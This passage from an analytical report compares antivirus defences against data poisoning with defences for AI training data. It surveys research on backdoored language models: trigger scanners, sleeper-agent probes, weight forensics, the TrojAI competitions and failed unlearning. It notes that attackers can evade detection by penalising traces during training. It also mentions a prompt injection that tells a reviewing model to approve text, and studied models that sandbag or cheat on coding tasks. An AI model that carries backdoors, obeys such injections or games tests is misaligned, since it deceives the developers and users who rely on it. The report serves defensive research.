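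Developers often asked Microsoft to put their programs on a list of approved software in advance. Microsoft answered that its systems worked better when they encountered software as it naturally reached customers. According to its *Software developer FAQ*, Microsoft still turns down such requests, although consistent signing may quickly get a program onto its list of known software. Much more rarely, Microsoft adds the publisher's certificate to a list of trusted publishers.

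Counting how many customers' machines had each file would have exposed the 300 or so doctored files of 2013, because no customer had them. Later attackers tried to fake that kind of evidence. Parikh and colleagues describe synthetic traffic, aimed at Windows 8, meant to quickly build a good reputation for a digital certificate. The abstract of their 2018 Black Hat talk, *Protecting the Protector*, describes such fake reports as attempts to poison Microsoft's training data so that its classifier would mistake certain malware for harmless software. These attempts were closer to data poisoning in the strict sense than the 2013 attacks were, because they targeted a machine-learning model rather than a signature.

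Microsoft noticed an unusually high share of traffic that its models had not classified. The attackers had guessed the main features, which were timing, traffic volume and the certificate. Microsoft then built more models that used additional features, and together the models filtered the fake reports out of the training data.

The account comes entirely from Microsoft. A chart compares the share of traffic classified with and without the extra models from February to May 2017. The slides don't say how many reports were fake, how many genuine ones the filter discarded, or how much malware benefited before the team stepped in. The episode is good evidence that attackers can forge signs of popularity, but weaker evidence that a vendor can reliably detect the forgery.

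A vendor that discarded all reports from anonymous sources to keep out a few forgeries would also lose some unusually useful reports. Batchelder and Jia reported that about one in 100,000 of Microsoft's customer machines used Tor. Those machines seemed to be infected four times as often as ordinary ones, and they sent junk reports at only a tenth of the normal rate.

Criminals also buy good reputations for their malware. Malwarebytes' *Fake malware-signing service Fox Tempest dismantled by Microsoft* describes a service whose customers uploaded malware to a portal and got it back with a valid signature. The service had obtained its signing certificates by fraud, and each lasted only 72 hours.

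Distrust of a certificate can extend to everything that depends on it, just as trust can. In 2026, after a security incident at the certificate company DigiCert, Microsoft added rules to its Defender antivirus product to catch files signed with compromised certificates. DigiCert had revoked 60 certificates, but Microsoft's rules were too broad and also flagged DigiCert's legitimate root certificates, on which many others depend. According to TechRepublic's *Microsoft Defender Bug Triggers False Malware Alerts for DigiCert Certificates*, some organisations took the alerts for real infections and rebuilt whole systems.

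Web text has nothing as informative as a signature. A page's address identifies a domain but not the author of each paragraph, and the domain may have changed owners. Carlini and colleagues call any notion of which domains to trust "ad-hoc at best". A crawl also shows only that a page exists, whereas Microsoft can see how many machines have a file.

Graf and colleagues propose separating a page's main text from what visitors added. A comment-aware extractor would either remove comments or filter them more strictly. Developers could also give less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account.

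Nobody has tested these proposals, but the team's formula gives a rough estimate of what the extractor could achieve. If it removed nine out of ten of the planted comments that now survive extraction, the overall chance of getting a planted comment from a random page into the training data would fall from 0.13% to about 0.013%. An attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents would then have to try about 1.9 million pages, up from 190,000. Graf and colleagues found comments by looking for the marks of known commenting software, so a developer could start with the same method. Removing comments would not stop a hostile page owner from putting poison in the main text.

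The downside of removing comments is harder to estimate. Comments appear on only 3.4% of crawled pages, so removing all of them would hardly shrink a corpus. But they include a lot of ordinary conversation, in which people ask for help and correct one another, and a developer may want a model to learn from that.

Published pipelines currently make little use of a document's source. Olmo 3's filters start with a blocklist of addresses, and almost all the later ones examine the text. The English check, for example, requires that a language classifier rate a document at least 65% likely to be English and that the document contain at least two very common English words. According to Graf and colleagues, such filters weren't designed to detect hostile text.

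Source weighting fits fine-tuning better, because the developer has chosen each dataset and often knows who made it. Microsoft tells software developers that the best way to avoid false alarms is to publish through its store, because it verifies the programs there itself. A company has similar control over its fine-tuning examples if it commissions them from people it knows, but not if it downloads them from an unknown account, even if many other people have downloaded them.

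### Requiring independent confirmation

Agreement between sources is valuable only if they can make mistakes separately. If five antivirus engines each wrongly flag 1% of harmless files and their errors are independent, all five will wrongly flag about one harmless file in ten billion. If four of the engines copy the first, all five will wrongly flag one in a hundred. Real engines fall somewhere between the two, and the spread of Kaspersky's fake detections in 2010 showed that copying was common enough to matter.

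In a joint article for Securelist, Kaspersky and ESET defended vendors' use of multi-scanners as a first step towards more detailed analysis. Boris Sharov of Dr.Web went further and told KrebsOnSecurity that vendors who analyse every file themselves "will never be fooled like this". That is true of copied verdicts, but Microsoft's own systems examined the doctored printer software of 2013 and still misclassified it, so an attacker can also target the analysis itself.

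Full independence also takes a lot of work. One reader of the KrebsOnSecurity article objected that collaboration means dividing up the work, and that vendors who recheck everything their trusted colleagues have classified would only duplicate it. The objection has some force, since VirusTotal received about 640,000 files a day in 2021. Panda Security said that the companies others copy are partly responsible and should take care not to start the "false positive rumors".

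It is unclear how far the industry changed its habits. ITPro's *Kaspersky allegations*, a 2015 opinion piece, says that vendors came to trust shared databases less and did more of their own research, but it names no vendor that did so and gives no figures.

By 2018, Microsoft had responded by creating more independence inside the company. Parikh and colleagues combined models that differed in their features, training methods, training data and settings. Another model weighed the results, so a minority could decide the verdict. In one example, three models gave a file a 6% to 8% chance of being malware and a fourth, built on researchers' expertise, gave it 99%. The final verdict was malware, with a score of 91%.

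The team also tested the combination with ten added models that gave random answers. The share of malware caught fell only from 96.2% to 95.8%, and false alarms rose from 0.87% to 0.91%. This is Microsoft's own test, and random answers are easier to learn to ignore than wrong answers chosen by an attacker. The test also doesn't show what would happen if the same poisoned files reached the training data of several models at once.

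For web data, Carlini and colleagues mention the idea of trusting an image and caption only if the pair appears on many websites, so that an attacker would have to control many of them. They leave the details to future work, partly because a solution would depend on how each developer processes and deduplicates the data.

Websites copy one another at least as freely as antivirus engines do. Deduplication removed three-quarters of the documents that had passed Olmo 3's first filters. Many of those were probably the same page crawled again, and others were copies on different sites, so the number of times a claim appears would be a poor measure of how many people had checked it. EMBER2024 could list the known ties between a few dozen antivirus companies, but nobody has such a list for the owners of 40 million web hosts.

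A rule that favored repeated content could help an attacker, who could satisfy it by posting the same claim under thousands of blog articles. The rule would also discard original material found on only one site, such as a photograph or a repair tip that only one hobbyist knows.

Combining several filters, as Microsoft combines models, would not solve the problem either if they all measure the same kind of thing. The filters used for FineWeb, C4 and DCLM-baseline let through very different shares of Poison Fountain's faulty text, but none checks whether a statement is true. Independent confirmation carries over best to human ratings, because a developer can choose several raters who have no contact with one another.

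### Sharing reports of attacks

In 2013, Jia and Batchelder told an audience of competitors about a Microsoft error that had affected hundreds of thousands of customers, although companies have good reasons to keep such errors quiet. They also recommended ways to limit the damage from poisoning attacks. Their slides listed the SHA-1 hashes of several crafted files, which other vendors could use to search their own collections for exact copies. The list included the two files that had reached AV-Test's test set.

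It is unclear how much the exchange helped. Kaspersky Lab says the vendors who met privately in Berlin wanted to compare incidents, work out the motive and agree on a plan of action. ITPro called the meeting "quite effective", but Eugene Kaspersky recalled no breakthrough, and AVG's bad samples had stopped months earlier.

Sharing can also spread the problem, since the vendors' sample exchanges carried the crafted files from one company to the next. Each company that forwarded a file made it look more important and encouraged others to write useless detections for it. Batchelder and Jia argued that vendors needed more control over what they passed on.

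Security researchers have shared weaknesses in AI training data in much the same way. Carlini and colleagues contacted the maintainers of all ten image datasets, and researchers at Wikimedia acknowledged the timing problem before the paper came out. They were reporting possible attacks, whereas Microsoft reported attacks that had already happened. It is unclear whether large AI developers tell one another about poisoned data they find in their own collections. Public catalogues such as MITRE ATLAS cover some incidents, but another company can do little with an entry that includes no model measurements and no file count.

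AI developers would also need to exchange something other than hashes, such as lists of domains that have changed hands or the name and version of a poisoned fine-tuning dataset. A malware file has the same hash in every vendor's collection, but a planted comment sits among different text on every page, so the pages have different hashes. Two developers who use different extraction software will store even the same page differently, and the attacker can reword the comment each time.

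Publishing screening filters also involves a tradeoff. It lets attackers practise against them, but it lets outsiders measure what gets through, as Graf and colleagues did with the Allen Institute's filters. When a company keeps its filters secret, outsiders have to trust its claim that they work.

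## Which controls do not carry over, and why?

Security vendors also have controls that depend on properties of software that most web text lacks. For example, a vendor can run a program and watch what it does, but the text of a page about bicycle brakes has no behavior to observe.

### Running the item

A sandbox runs a suspicious file and can record it encrypting documents or contacting a server that criminals use. Severi and colleagues used one that ran each program for up to 120 seconds. The recorded behaviour doesn't depend on what the uploader or any other antivirus engine reported about the file. In Kaspersky's 2010 test, a vendor that ran the falsely labelled files would have seen them do nothing harmful, which was a good reason to doubt the label.

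A sandbox doesn't stop clean-label poisoning, because the poisoned programs really are harmless and the sandbox passes them, as the attacker intends. It passed all 75 of the goodware programs that Severi and colleagues had managed to mark. Against this attack, being able to run the file gives a security vendor no advantage over an AI developer, who can't run a web page.

The closest equivalent for text would be to train a small model on a batch of documents and see how its behaviour changes. That is slow, and the developer would have to know which change to look for.

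Code is a partial exception. Running it would expose some of the faults in Poison Fountain's output, such as calls to functions that don't exist. A sandbox would also record the extra upload in the *SilentCall* training examples. But a program with a security flaw usually runs correctly and passes its ordinary tests, so a developer needs a tool that looks for the flaw itself. Microsoft researchers used one such tool, CodeQL, to count known types of weakness in code that models had written (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026, *The Trigger in the Haystack*). A developer could scan training code in the same way, but would miss any flaw the tool has no rule for.

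Formal mathematics allows a stricter test, because a proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the stated assumptions. But it doesn't verify the English explanation beside the proof. It would also accept a valid proof with a trigger phrase in its comments, as in a clean-label attack.

### Testing a release on clean files

Antivirus vendors test each update before release by scanning a large collection of clean software. Any alarm must be false, so the vendor can fix it before customers see it. Kaspersky wrote in 2012 that it did this semi-automatically in the early 1990s, automatically from the late 1990s, and hourly from 2004. In a typical mistake, an analyst wrote a signature that matched a code library which some malware shared with 10,000 other programs.

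Kaspersky called the clean collection necessary but "nowhere near enough". One gap is that the collection can't include software that doesn't exist yet. The programs Kaspersky wrongly blocked in November 2012 were new updates that resembled doctored copies already in its malware database.

The test also misses backdoors in malware detectors. When Severi and colleagues poisoned the standard EMBER detector, its false-alarm rate rose by less than 0.1 percentage points on average. An attacker who wants malware to pass as goodware has no reason to raise that rate, and Severi and colleagues note that a rise would probably make a security company suspicious.

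A developer can likewise test a language model on thousands of ordinary questions before release. This finds general damage but misses backdoors, because a backdoored model answers ordinary questions normally. Scanning the model's files for malware doesn't help either, because a learned backdoor contains no malicious code. Microsoft treats malicious code in model files and poisoned weights as separate threats, and recommends malware scanners only for the first.

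### Looking for an unknown trigger

There are too many possible triggers for the developer to test one by one. A model with a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens has about 119 trillion possible three-token phrases. Researchers instead look for traces that the trigger leaves in the model.

The scanner built by Bullwinkel and colleagues works because models tend to memorise their poisoned training examples. It prompts a model with only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message, and the model often reproduces training examples. The scanner makes 510 attempts with different settings and collects the phrases that recur. It then checks whether each phrase draws the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt, makes the output more predictable and changes what the model writes.

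The scanner detected 36 of 41 models trained to give one fixed reply after a trigger, with no false alarms on 13 clean models. The models ranged from 270 million to 14 billion parameters. It also detected five of six models trained to write insecure code. It didn't always need the exact trigger, because parts of a trigger often set off the backdoor. But the team had trained all but two of the 47 backdoored models itself, and an attacker could train a model to respond only to the exact trigger.

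The method also depends on memorisation. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) found only weak signs of memorisation in their own backdoored model.

Haselhorst and colleagues train a clean public model to copy the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the hidden one, so the two models differ most on prompts close to the trigger. In one test, the suspect quoted Voldemort when a user professed an obsessive love of Harry Potter. The method ranked 518 groups of prompts by how much the models differed, and the relevant groups came near the top. The ranking scored 0.78, where a perfect ranking scores 1 and a random order scored 0.18. For a model triggered by a fixed deployment tag, the ranking scored only 0.40, against 0.17 for a random order.

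A defender can use the ranking to decide where to look, but it doesn't identify the trigger. It also works only if some of the prompts are close to the trigger or the hidden behaviour. The researchers specified a few groups of such prompts by hand, and they argue that any large collection of prompts would contain similar groups.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a way to read part of the trigger from the weights without running the suspect model. The method compares the fine-tuned model with the original it came from, then with several clean fine-tuned versions, to find a token that the suspect has become unusually sensitive to. It found a token from the trigger in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models. An attacker who knew the method and penalised this trace during training defeated it every time, and the backdoor still worked perfectly.

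That attacker controlled the training process. Someone who only plants documents on the web can't add a penalty to a developer's training. Khilar reviews cryptographic proofs that some backdoors are undetectable even to a defender who has all the weights, but these proofs also assume that the attacker builds the weights. One opposing argument holds that a model can learn a backdoor from poisoned data only if the trigger is learnable, in which case a defender should be able to learn it too.

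Khilar's method needs a trusted original model, but if the poison entered during pretraining, the original is poisoned too. Haselhorst and colleagues' method partly avoids this problem because its clean model can come from a different model family.

The broadest evidence comes from a programme run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes competitions in which teams had to tell backdoored models from clean ones. In one round on large language models, where every trigger worked more than 95% of the time, the best four detectors separated the two groups perfectly. When the evaluators then tried the same detectors on 12 models with less reliable triggers, the worst result was close to guessing. This drop isn't inevitable, since most detectors in an earlier round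 on question answering lost little accuracy on weaker backdoors.

An unreliable trigger can still help an attacker who gets many attempts, for example against a model with many users. Reese and colleagues also caution that the programme left out models much larger than seven billion parameters, so even its perfect scores may not apply to the systems most people use.

Developers can also watch for a backdoor while the model is in use. Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* describes simple classifiers that use a model's internal activity to predict when it is about to misbehave. They separated bad responses from normal ones almost perfectly in the test models, without any information about the trigger. Developers could use such a probe to block bad responses, but they can't use it to certify a model before release, because there is nothing to detect until someone uses the trigger.

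### Withdrawing a mistake

A vendor can withdraw a faulty signature. Microsoft corrected its 2013 printer error within eight hours. Kaspersky wrote in 2012 that a corrected signature normally reached customers in one to three hours, but sometimes took one to three days. To shorten the wait, its products began to check each detection with an online service before showing an alert. If the service listed the signature as faulty, the product turned it off at once.

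Quick recall doesn't fully carry over even within the antivirus industry. A vendor can quickly withdraw a bad signature because each signature is a separate record. A machine-learning detector has no such record for a backdoor, whose effect is spread through the model's parameters. The vendor can block individual malware files that it knows about, but to remove the backdoor it has to find the poisoned files and retrain.

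A foundation-model developer can also react quickly by returning to an earlier version of the model or filtering out a known bad output, such as a command containing the attacker's address. But the earlier version may have been trained on the same pretraining data, and a filter stops only behaviour that somebody has noticed. If the developer has published the weights, it can't recall downloaded copies.

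Removing the cause is much slower. Graf and colleagues note that repairing poisoned pretraining may require retraining the model from scratch, and even that works only if the developer can find the poison. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, researchers manipulated 1% of a training set and found that retraining without 80% of the manipulated items wasn't enough to remove the harm. The problem would be worse with an attack that needs only a fixed number of documents. If an attacker planted 2,000 documents and the developer found 80% of them, the remaining 400 would still exceed the 250 that created a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments.

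### Unlearning and tracing

Unlearning methods adjust a finished model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. They require much less computation than retraining. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2025) found that the methods they tested failed against several types of poisoning, and concluded that such methods offer little benefit over retraining. *Position* (2026), which argues that researchers overuse the term "unlearning", calls poisoning an especially informative test. A model can stop reproducing a poisoned document and still show the behaviour it learned from that document.

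One common method, gradient ascent, trains the model to do worse on the poisoned examples. According to *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026), this can leave the trigger active but make it produce a different wrong answer. A developer who checked only for the original wrong answer would think the repair had worked.

Some results are more hopeful. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* found that one method, Selective Synaptic Dampening, could remove a simple backdoor when the defender had identified only 10% of the poison. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) built on that method and cut the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%.

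A defender may not need to know the attacker's trigger to suppress a backdoor. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Some made the model switch language, and others made it change its tone, write in capitals or lower case, or repeat a fixed sentence. The team then trained each model to ignore one trigger and checked whether the others still worked. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, removing the German backdoor, or either of the two that controlled capital letters, also suppressed the French one.

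A developer could therefore plant its own harmless backdoors and remove them later, hoping this would also remove an attacker's. But the fixed-sentence backdoors mostly survived the removal of the other kinds in all the models. A backdoor that makes an agent issue one memorised command may be closer to a fixed sentence than to a change of language, so it could survive too, though nobody has tested this.

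Finding a trace of the trigger doesn't necessarily show how to remove the backdoor. Khilar restored all the weights the method had examined to their original values, and the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports a similar result for models that switch languages when triggered. Some internal features showed almost perfectly whether a trigger was present but didn't necessarily control the response. Suppressing certain other features did stop the switch. Reese and colleagues still consider complete removal without damage to normal performance an unsolved problem.

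An unlearning service could give attackers another way to attack a model. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning for language models, warns that if a developer lets users submit text to be forgotten, a hostile user could submit text chosen to damage the model.

Tracing works back from a bad behaviour to the data that caused it. *Using Influence Functions to Unlearn Poisons* estimates how much each training item contributed to a bad result. It then alters the test item and looks for training items whose estimated influence drops sharply, which is a sign of poison. Retraining without those items reliably removed the effects of three attacks. All three were on image models, so the result is only weak evidence about pretraining on trillions of tokens.

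The memorised text that Bullwinkel and colleagues extract may be more useful at that scale. If a scanner recovers a trigger phrase, the developer can search the whole corpus for it, which takes much less computation than estimating the influence of billions of documents. The search would miss a trigger that has no fixed wording, such as the code layout in *Poison with Style*.

Ordinary later training doesn't reliably undo poisoning either. It weakened the brand bias that Graf and colleagues planted, but the agent backdoors of Hu and colleagues survived it. Bouger and colleagues briefly trained their backdoored models on clean text, roughly 84 million tokens, and the backdoors worked as well as before, probably because ordinary text almost never contains the trigger.

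### Reviewing the doubtful items

VirusTotal received about 640,000 files a day in 2021. If an analyst needed half an hour for each, a vendor would need 40,000 analysts working eight-hour days. Common Crawl's August 2026 crawl collected about 153 million pages a day, some 240 times as many. Reese and colleagues consider it impractical for any single organisation to vet outside data fully.

Malware vendors can use disagreement between antivirus engines to choose the few files worth an expert's time, such as a program that 20 engines flag and 50 pass. This doesn't carry over to web data because web filters score language and style, so a borderline score mostly shows that a page is badly written or hard to classify. Fluent, false advice about bicycle brakes wouldn't get a borderline score. Even for malware, disagreement between engines doesn't expose clean-label files.

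AI models could read far more than people can. At an assumed price of 10 cents per million tokens, reading all 5.93 trillion tokens of Olmo 3's training mix would cost about $593,000. That is a lot for a small laboratory but little for a company training one of the largest models.

Poisoned documents are so rare that most of the documents the reviewer flags would probably be clean. Suppose an attacker plants 250 documents among Olmo 3's 3.15 billion web documents, and the reviewer catches them all but also wrongly flags one clean document in 10,000. It would flag about 315,000 clean documents, or 1,260 for every poisoned one. An antivirus product with that ratio would be useless to its customers, but a model developer could discard everything flagged and lose only 0.01% of the documents.

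False alarms are therefore less of an obstacle for training data than for a shipped antivirus product, provided they don't fall mostly on one subject or dialect. Missed poison is a harder problem. A model reviewer should easily detect a document that ends in random tokens, like those in the 250-document experiment, but it would have less reason to reject a comment praising Citroën's reliability, which could be somebody's honest opinion. The harm comes from many such comments together, so a reviewer that reads one document at a time may accept them all.

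The rewriting test by Graf and colleagues doesn't settle this, because they didn't ask the model to look for manipulation. A page can also include a prompt injection that tells a reviewing model to approve the text. The model may have learned the same false claim from the web during its own training.

### One question and many

A malware detector has to answer one question: is this file malicious? Severi and colleagues write the attacker's aim in two parts. Here *F* is the clean detector, *F_b* the backdoored one, *X* a set of ordinary files and *X_b* malware carrying the trigger:

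*F_b(X) = F(X), and F_b(X_b) = harmless*

The backdoored detector should give the same results as the clean one on ordinary files but classify the marked malware as harmless. A detector can make only two kinds of error, and the vendor can count both. On EMBER's test set, the clean standard detector wrongly flagged 1.12% of harmless programs and missed 1.67% of malicious ones. The vendor doesn't know which files will carry a trigger, but it knows that the failure would be malware classified as harmless.

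A general model has no such list of errors. It can insert a security flaw, favour a car maker, leak a password or refuse a reasonable request, and a test for one of these may not detect the others. Bullwinkel and colleagues faced this problem even though their scanner doesn't need to know the trigger. To decide whether a candidate phrase was harmful, they needed one score for fixed replies and another for insecure code, and a backdoor that did something else could require a third.

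Having only two labels, "malicious" and "harmless", doesn't always help the defender. One well-known method, Neural Cleanse, looks for backdoors in image classifiers by measuring how small a change would push images into each label. A label that is unusually easy to reach suggests a backdoor. Severi and colleagues point out that the method's designers had many labels in mind. With only two, there is almost nothing to compare.

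The best counterexample on the AI side is the method of Haselhorst and colleagues, which needs no list of bad behaviours. They also applied it to models that deliberately underperformed on tests, cheated on coding tasks or censored political topics. But the method only measures how unusual a response is, so a person still has to decide whether the response is wrong. For example, a developer might have trained a model to refuse to discuss a political topic, which another developer might regard as censorship.

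A bad response also doesn't prove that somebody planted it. Reese and colleagues found that clean models can develop what they call natural trojans, such as an image classifier's association of cows with grassy backgrounds. Some of their detectors wrongly flagged these as deliberate backdoors.

Developers can narrow the question when they give a model a specific job. A company that uses an agent only to edit code in one project can forbid it to contact outside addresses and log every attempt. That would block the upload in *SilentCall* whatever the trigger was. It wouldn't stop the same agent from writing a security flaw into the project, because writing code is its job.
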